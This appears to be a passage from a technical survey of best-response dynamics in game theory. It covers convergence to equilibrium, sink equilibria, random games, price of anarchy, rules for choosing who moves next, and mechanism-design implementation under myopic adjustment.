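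When players best-respond in random order, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every finite weakly acyclic game. Suppose an equilibrium is always at most $L$ best responses away. With $n$ players, each equally likely to move at each turn, the next $L$ turns follow such a path with probability at least $1/n^L$ if best responses are unique. The probability that play has not reached an equilibrium after $k$ stretches of $L$ turns is at most $(1 - 1/n^L)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, although the bound allows for a very long wait.

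It is hard to tell whether a game is weakly acyclic, so researchers look for sufficient conditions. One is that the game still has exactly one equilibrium after any deletion of strategies. If deletions may leave one or more equilibria, two-player games are still guaranteed to be weakly acyclic, but some games with three players and three strategies each are not. Extra equilibria can thus make it harder for play to reach an equilibrium.

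### Where random play ends up

If a game is not weakly acyclic, random play may be trapped in a *sink equilibrium*, a set of profiles in which best responses lead from each profile to every other but never out of the set. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. *Preference graphs* (2025) notes that some authors use the term for sets that no improvement, best or otherwise, leads out of. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink with one profile. In matching pennies, all four profiles form a single sink. The three-by-three game in which best-responding could miss the only equilibrium has two sinks: the equilibrium and the cycle of four profiles.

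Every finite game has a sink. To find one, we can start at any profile and keep moving to profiles that best responses can reach but cannot return from. This process must end because the number of profiles is finite, and it can end only in a sink. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, point out that random best-responding enters a sink with probability 1. It then visits every profile in the sink again and again. A game is weakly acyclic exactly when each of its sinks is a single profile.

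The difficulty of finding the sinks depends on how the game is described. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) shows that an algorithm can find them in time nearly proportional to the size of the full payoff table, but that table grows exponentially with the number of players. For games with short descriptions, such as congestion games in which players add different amounts to the load, Mirrokni and Skopalik prove that deciding whether a sink with more than one profile exists is PSPACE-complete.

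### What happens in a typical game

Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* how often best-responding reaches a pure equilibrium across all games. They drew every payoff independently at random, which makes every pattern of unique best responses equally likely. They started play at a random profile and compared taking turns in a fixed rotation with choosing a random player for each turn. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so no schedule can reach one more often than that.

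Under the fixed rotation, success becomes vanishingly rare. Let $q$ be the smallest number of combinations of other players' strategies that any player can face. With more than two players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

For 30 players with two strategies each, this is about 3.5%. The reasoning is similar to the birthday problem, in which two people in a small group are surprisingly likely to share a birthday. A player who faces the same combination twice makes the same choice both times, so when players take turns in a fixed order, play repeats from there. Such a repeat typically occurs after about $\sqrt{q}$ turns, and the chance of hitting an equilibrium on any one turn is about $1/q$, so the total chance of reaching one is about $1/\sqrt{q}$.

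Repeated best-responding under a rotation always converges in NBR-solvable games and potential games, so both classes must also be a vanishing share of all games. The 2011 theorem therefore covers a small class of games, and it is useful mainly because some engineered systems belong to that class.

When the next player to move is chosen at random, play reaches an equilibrium in nearly every large game that has one. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) proved this for games with many players and two strategies each. Heinrich and colleagues found the same in simulations with more strategies, even with only three or four players. They also tested rotations with extra random turns added to the repeating pattern. With longer patterns, play reached an equilibrium more often but took more steps to get there.

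*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) fills most of the gap left by those simulations with a proof. It calls a game connected if it has an equilibrium and best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium. Among games that have an equilibrium and no ties, the connected share approaches 1 as the number of players grows, however many strategies they have. As the number of strategies grows, the share approaches about 98.7% with three players and 99.998% with four. Players who best-respond in random order always reach an equilibrium in a connected game, though they may take very long. For example, a random game with 30 players and two strategies each has about a billion profiles and, on average, one equilibrium.

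Two-player games are an exception. Extra turns in a row change nothing, because the player has already best-responded, so random turns visit the same profiles as a rotation. With $m$ strategies each, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$, or 18% when $m$ is 100. Karelas and colleagues counted the cycles that cause the failures. When the players' payoffs are independent, the number of cycles, counting equilibria as cycles, grows like half the logarithm of $m$, and the longest is roughly $\sqrt{m}$ long. When the payoffs are identical, the only cycles are equilibria.

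Even a little common interest between players can make best-responding converge. Karelas and colleagues cite a result on two-player games in which the players' payoffs in each cell are equal with some fixed probability and independent otherwise. For any such probability above zero, best-responding reaches an equilibrium with high probability when there are many strategies.

### Typical success and worst-case failure

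These results are consistent with the earlier theorem that in any game with at least two equilibria, some fair schedule prevents convergence. That theorem is about whether a bad schedule exists for a given game, while the random-games results are about how many games converge under a fixed schedule. The three-node routing game can cycle forever under some schedules, but if turns are random, it does so with probability zero.

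However, even plain rotation, one of the most natural ways to organise updates, fails in almost all large random games. A designer who can choose the schedule should therefore add some randomness unless the game's structure makes it unnecessary. We can infer little about real systems from the percentages, because real payoffs are not independent random numbers. Routing preferences, for example, depend on contracts, and payoffs in a congestion game all depend on the same loads.

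### Rules that use a little memory

Random turns require some way to choose who moves next. If everyone may move at every step, players can get a similar effect if each keeps its current strategy with some probability and otherwise best-responds. Johnston and colleagues note that this rule, called best-responding with inertia, reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. The rule is uncoupled and uses only the current profile. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule of this kind can succeed in every game that has an equilibrium, but the share of such games in which best-responding with inertia fails tends to zero as the number of players grows.

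A three-player example from Jaggard and colleagues shows why some failures are unavoidable. While player 3 uses strategy 2, the other two play matching pennies. The only equilibrium requires player 3 to use strategy 1, but strategy 2 is always one of its best responses. Player 3 cannot tell from the current profile whether the others are also best-responding. A rule that made it leave strategy 2 would therefore also make it leave an equilibrium in some other game where its payoffs are the same. To avoid this, player 3 must stay at strategy 2, so the other two never settle.

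Remembering one more profile solves this. Player 3 can then see that the others have just moved, so it knows it may experiment. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that a randomised rule based on the last two profiles succeeds in every game that has an equilibrium. If best responses are unique, the current profile is enough for two players, or for three when one of them has only two strategies. Jaggard and colleagues proved that the current profile isn't enough for any larger size of game.

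Without randomness, their rule based on three profiles works as a systematic search. The players agree in advance on an order in which to test all the profiles, and playing a profile twice in a row marks it as the current candidate. Each player then stays unless it is dissatisfied, and if anyone switches, they all go on to the next profile in the list. Testing one candidate takes three steps, so 30 players with two strategies each might need about three billion steps. The players must also move together and play strategies that may be bad for them during the search, so the incentive results for best-responding don't apply. Jaggard and colleagues conjecture that two profiles are not always enough for a deterministic rule, but the question is still open.

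### Starting again from a random profile

A computer that simulates the players can escape a cycle by restarting from a different profile. Lee, Hildebrand and colleagues (2026) do this in *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications*, for games in which each player chooses whole numbers subject to limits such as a budget. Standard optimisation software can compute each best response. If play hasn't settled after a fixed number of rounds, the program restarts from a random profile. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p > 0$, the method finds an equilibrium with probability 1, after an average of $1/p$ attempts.

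Most earlier methods could handle only two or three players. On 135 test games with up to 30 players, random restarts found an equilibrium in 128. A leading exact method found equilibria in 33 games on its own and in 128 with random restarts added. Lee and colleagues also solved a game based on real data from Minnesota, in which 84 counties decide where to inspect boats for invasive species.

Failing to find an equilibrium after restarts does not show that the game has none. In a distributed system, the players would also need some way to agree that play has failed and to restart together.

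## How good is the outcome that is reached

The 2011 theorem gives conditions under which play settles and nobody gains by disobeying. Neither property guarantees a good outcome for the players as a group. For example, suppose two neighbouring transmitters each choose low or high power. High power makes a transmitter's own signal clearer but drowns out its neighbour's.

| | Transmitter 2: low | Transmitter 2: high |
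|---|---|---|
| **Transmitter 1: low** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Transmitter 1: high** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A transmitter earns 1 more on high power than on low power, whatever the other does, so low power is a never-best-response for both. Elimination leaves (high, high), where each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if both used low power.

The game also has a clear outcome, because each transmitter has its own elimination sequence in which the other gives up low power first. The transmitter can then get a payoff of only 0 or 1, and (high, high) gives it 1, so that is its best remaining profile. Both halves of the theorem therefore hold. Best-responding reaches (high, high) in one round under every schedule, and neither transmitter can gain by being the only one to stay on low power, yet both do worse than if both had stayed on low power.

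### When the outcome must be efficient

An outcome is Pareto efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none. A clear outcome is Pareto efficient if at least one player makes the first elimination in its own sequence and no other profile is as good for that player as the equilibrium. Because that player eliminates first, the clear-outcome condition applies to it in the full game, so every other profile makes it worse off. The prisoner's dilemma has no such player, because each transmitter does best when it alone uses high power.

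If another profile ties with the equilibrium for that player, the guarantee is weaker. No profile can be strictly better for everyone, but one may be better for the others and equally good for that player.

Ties are common in routing because a node's payoff depends only on its own route. The stable tree is still Pareto efficient if there is no dispute wheel. As each node settles in turn, only one next hop gives it its highest-ranked remaining route, so any profile at least as good for every node must be the same tree.

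A Pareto-efficient outcome may not have the highest total value. In the roommate example, best-responding paired Ben with Cal and Ana with Dee, and the pairs had values of 6 and 1. Pairing Ana with Ben and Cal with Dee would have raised the total from 7 to 9, but the first pairing is still Pareto efficient because Ben and Cal would both lose from the change.

### The price of anarchy

Researchers often compare totals instead, which makes sense when payoffs share a scale such as money or minutes. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, and the *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. An NBR-solvable game has only one equilibrium, so the two are equal. In other games, the difference between them shows how much the total cost depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

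Suppose four towns need to connect to the same exchange. An old cable costs 10 and a new one costs 4, and the towns on a cable split its cost equally. If all four use the new cable, each pays 1 and none would switch. If all four use the old cable, each pays 2.50, and a town that switched alone would pay 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 10/4 = 2.5 and the price of stability is 1.

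When the towns take turns, the starting profile largely determines where they end up:

| Towns on old cable | Each pays on old | If one switches to new | Each pays on new | If one switches to old | Final cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 4 | | | old |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2 | 4 | 2.50 | depends on who moves first |
| 2 | 5 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.33 | new |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 5 | new |
| 0 | | | 1 | 10 | new |

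Of the 16 starting profiles, 11 always lead to the new cable and one stays on the old cable. In the other four, a single town is on the new cable and every town wants to switch. If that town moves first, it joins the others on the old cable and all four stay there. If one of the others moves first, all four end up on the new cable.

If the old cable cost 16, staying on it would still be an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy would be 4. In such cost-sharing networks, the price of anarchy cannot exceed the number of players. At an equilibrium, no player pays more than the full cost of the path it would use in the cheapest network. That path costs no more than the whole network, so *n* players together pay at most *n* times that network's cost.

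The best equilibrium can also be wasteful. Suppose two towns can share a cable that costs 11, or build their own for 10 and 5 respectively. Sharing has the lowest total cost, at 5.50 each. But the second town prefers to pay 5 for its own cable, and the first then builds its own for 10 instead of paying 11 alone. The total is 15, so the price of stability is 15/11, or about 1.36. This game is NBR-solvable with a clear outcome, which is Pareto efficient because the second town would lose 0.50 by sharing.

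Starting from the cheapest network limits the damage. When players split costs equally, Rosenthal's function assigns a cable of cost $c$ with $k$ users the value

$$c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}\right).$$

The function is never less than the cable's real cost, and at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times that cost, where $n$ is the number of players. Best-responding in turn never raises the function, so if the players start from the lowest-cost arrangement, the final cost exceeds the lowest cost by at most the same factor. This factor is about 2.1 for four players and 5.2 for a hundred. From an arbitrary start, the only guarantee is a factor of 4 for four players and 100 for a hundred.

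### Choosing who moves next

With three towns on the old cable, a planner who chose which town moved first would determine which cable they all used. Feldman and colleagues study how much such a planner can achieve. They measure a rule for choosing the next mover by its *inefficiency*. For each starting profile, they divide the cost of the worst equilibrium the rule may lead to by the cost of the best equilibrium that any order of best responses could reach from there. The inefficiency is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 for a perfect rule and never exceeds the price of anarchy.

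One natural rule, Max-Cost, gives the next turn to whoever pays the most among the players who want to switch. In the four-town example, the lone town on the new cable moves first, so everyone ends up on the old one. Feldman and colleagues show that the rule can do as badly as the price of anarchy allows. Suppose ten players choose among links costing 100, 99 and 10, with one player on the first link, nine on the second and none on the third. Max-Cost picks the player on the first link, who joins the nine because a tenth of 99 is slightly less than 10. Everyone now pays 9.90, and nobody will pay 10 to open the third link. If one of the nine had moved first, it would have switched to the third link to pay 10 instead of 11, and the others would have followed, bringing the total cost to 10 instead of 99.

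Another rule, Min-Path, picks the player whose best response is the path with the lowest full cost. It is optimal when all players have the same two endpoints. The first mover's new path becomes cheaper to share, and everyone who moves later chooses it too. The planner therefore determines the final path by choosing the first mover.

Min-Path works less well when players travel different distances. A short path may have a low total cost even though it uses an expensive link, and once one player chooses that link, everyone passing through follows. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which players start at the same point and have different destinations along a line. With ten segments, Min-Path leads to a network that costs about 46, while letting the player with the longest journey move first would reduce the cost to about 10. If the starting points also differ, the inefficiency can grow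 exponentially with the number of segments. When the starting point is shared, a planner who knows the whole network can compute the best order quickly.

Both rules are *local*: they compare players only by a few numbers, such as each player's cost now and after moving. If a local rule picks a player with one set of numbers over a player with another, it must always do so. Feldman and colleagues construct two networks that contain the same two kinds of player but need opposite choices between them, so every local rule chooses wrongly in at least one network. With 24 players, the wrong choice leads to a cost of 202 instead of 34 in the first network, and 164 instead of 30 in the second.

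Even a planner who knows everything may not find a good order, because finding one can be computationally hard. Feldman and colleagues prove this with a network in which the best order requires splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-hard problem. Any other order leads to a cost that grows in proportion to the number of players.

They also studied jobs that choose among *m* identical machines, where the social cost is the load on the busiest machine. The price of anarchy is $2m/(m+1)$, and no local rule can guarantee a better ratio, including moving the longest job first, which settles *n* jobs within *n* steps. An order that makes play settle quickly may therefore not improve the outcome.

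The planner does better when jobs have equal length and share a fee for each machine they use. The best equilibrium then uses as many machines as possible, and a local rule for choosing which job moves next always reaches the best equilibrium available. If the fullest machine has at least the ideal number of jobs and one of them can gain by moving, that job moves next. Otherwise, a job on the emptiest machine moves if it can gain.

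Often no planner controls the order of turns, but occasional mistakes can help. If all four towns are on the old cable and one switches by mistake, they end up on the new cable with probability 3/4 when turns are random and nobody makes another mistake. Getting back to the old cable takes at least three mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the towns therefore spend nearly all their time on the new cable.

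When mistakes are rare, logit players in a game with an exact potential spend most of their time in profiles where the potential is close to its maximum. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) notes that the profile with the highest potential is also the best for the group if total welfare rises with the potential, and studies how quickly players can get close to such an equilibrium.

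### Before play settles

The price of anarchy covers only equilibria, which players may reach slowly or not at all. Mirrokni, in *Convergence in competitive Games*, gives this as a reason why a small price of anarchy doesn't guarantee good performance. Suppose that in the three-by-three game with one equilibrium and a cycle of four profiles, the equilibrium gave each player a payoff of 100. It would be the best profile in the game, so the price of anarchy would be 1. But players who started in the cycle would stay there, and their combined payoff would average 1.25 instead of 200.

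In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) proposed the *price of sinking*, a measure that accounts for such cycles. It is the best possible total divided by the average total under random play in the worst sink. In this game it is 200/1.25 = 160.

In other games, the players do well long before they settle. Suppose each of *n* radio masts chooses which area to cover, and its payoff is the number of homes that it covers and no other mast does. Let *W* be the number of homes covered now and *V* the highest possible number. Each home counts towards at most one mast's payoff, so the current payoffs add up to at most *W*. Now consider what each mast would earn by switching alone to its place in the best plan. Every home that the best plan covers and the current one misses would count for at least one mast, so these payoffs add up to at least $V - W$. A randomly chosen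 mast that best-responds therefore gains, on average, at least

$$\frac{(V - W) - W}{n} = \frac{V - 2W}{n}.$$

Each switch raises total coverage by exactly what the mast gains, so the expected shortfall from $V/2$ shrinks by at least a fraction $2/n$ per turn. With 50 masts, 100 random turns bring expected coverage to at least 49% of the maximum, even if every mast starts switched off. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) proves a more general result. In games with diminishing returns whose potential is close to total welfare, a polynomial number of random best responses achieves nearly the fraction of maximum welfare that every equilibrium guarantees.

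Further rounds of best-responding may not improve the outcome. Suppose mast 1 can cover either of two villages with 10 homes each, and mast 2 can reach only the first. If mast 1 moves first and picks the first village, mast 2 adds nothing and can stay off. Neither can gain by switching, so coverage stays at 10 of a possible 20 homes. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) constructs games in which one round from an empty start leads to a poor equilibrium where play can remain. Extra rounds therefore can't guarantee a better outcome than the price of anarchy does.

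Every switch in the mast example raises the total, so the outcome never gets worse. In other potential games, a switch may raise the potential while lowering total welfare. *Assignment Games with Conflicts* (2013) therefore distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. One of its theorems shows that play soon reaches a good profile but allows worse ones afterwards. Another also covers all later profiles, because it relies on the potential, which never falls. The welfare guarantee in *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* likewise covers all later profiles.

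### What a designer can aim for

If the game leads to a bad outcome, a designer may be able to change the game. Charging each transmitter 2 for high power would make low power the better choice for both, so the outcome would be (low, low). But the designer has to know the payoffs to set the right charge. In economics, *implementation* is the general problem of designing a game that leads to a desirable outcome when the designer doesn't know what the participants want.

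Cabrales and Serrano (2011) asked in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* which goals a designer can reach if participants adjust myopically. A goal is a rule that lists the acceptable outcomes for every combination of the participants' preferences. In each period, each participant may get a chance to switch to any message that gives it an outcome at least as good as the current one. For the designer to reach a goal, the game must eventually settle on an acceptable outcome from every start, and every acceptable outcome must be a possible resting point.

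They found that the goal must satisfy a condition they call *quasimonotonicity*. If an outcome *a* is acceptable under some preferences, it must remain acceptable when preferences change, as long as everyone still strictly prefers *a* to every outcome they previously ranked strictly below it.

This is because if play can rest at *a* under the original preferences, every different outcome that a participant can bring about alone is strictly worse for that participant. Those outcomes are still strictly worse after the change, so play can still rest at *a*. If *a* were no longer acceptable, the game would have a bad resting point.

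Pareto efficiency satisfies quasimonotonicity as long as, for any two outcomes, someone prefers one to the other. A more lenient standard, which rejects an outcome only if everyone strictly prefers another, can violate it. Suppose Ana is indifferent between *x* and *y*, while Ben and Cal prefer *y*. The lenient standard accepts *x* because Ana doesn't strictly prefer *y*. If Ana comes to prefer *y* too, the standard rejects *x*. But quasimonotonicity requires *x* to remain acceptable, because nobody strictly preferred *x* to *y* before the change.

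With at least three participants, quasimonotonicity is sufficient if the designer can also punish people. For every acceptable outcome and every participant, there must be some outcome that the participant likes strictly less. Cabrales and Serrano prove this with a game in which each participant announces everyone's preferences, an acceptable outcome for those preferences, an alternative outcome and a number:

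1. If all participants agree on the preferences and the acceptable outcome, they get that outcome.
2. If exactly one disagrees, the others' announcement determines what happens. If it implies that the dissenter would strictly lose from the proposed alternative, the alternative is the outcome. Otherwise the dissenter gets a punishment.
3. In all other cases, the numbers select a participant, whose proposed alternative is the outcome.

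A participant who dissents alone can only lose if everyone else is honest. If everyone agrees on a false description, a participant whose preferences it misstates may be able to propose an outcome that they actually like at least as much as the agreed one. If nobody can, quasimonotonicity guarantees that the agreed outcome is still acceptable. The game needs at least three participants because with only two, nobody could tell which one dissented.

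When several participants disagree, each can choose a number that gets it selected, so it loses nothing by announcing its true preferences. Sooner or later, all of them happen to revise at once and tell the truth, and play settles. Simultaneous moves help here, whereas they caused endless cycles in the coordination game. However, the proof shows only that play settles eventually, and with many participants this could take a very long time.

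The results also hold for best responses, but only if participants choose each response tied for best with positive probability. A fixed tie-breaking rule, as in the 2011 framework, doesn't satisfy this. Participants must also know one another's preferences, but routers and other machines in a distributed protocol usually don't.

Cabrales and Serrano acknowledge that some of their games may be too complex for the simple participants they assume. They find some encouragement in a laboratory experiment where a similar game produced the desired outcome about 80% of the time, though it did substantially worse when the designer could not punish dissenters. Matsushima (2001) had designed simpler games, in which each participant makes one announcement about its own and its neighbours' preferences. From any set of announcements, some series of best responses leads to everyone being honest, and once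 everyone is honest, no series of best responses leads away from that.

A designer can achieve more goals by requiring only that play end up among the acceptable outcomes, not that it be able to reach every one of them. Play may then keep moving among several acceptable outcomes. The condition a goal must meet becomes much weaker, and often has no effect when there are many acceptable outcomes.

If participants know only their own preferences, the goal must also be incentive compatible. This means that when the others report honestly, each participant must do at least as well on average by reporting honestly as by lying, given their beliefs about the others. Cabrales and Serrano prove that a strict version of this condition, together with a version of quasimonotonicity for private information, is sufficient in economies where at least three people divide up goods and everyone always gets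 some of each. Their proof assumes that participants learn nothing about one another from earlier rounds, either because they forget each outcome or because newcomers with the same preferences and beliefs replace them.
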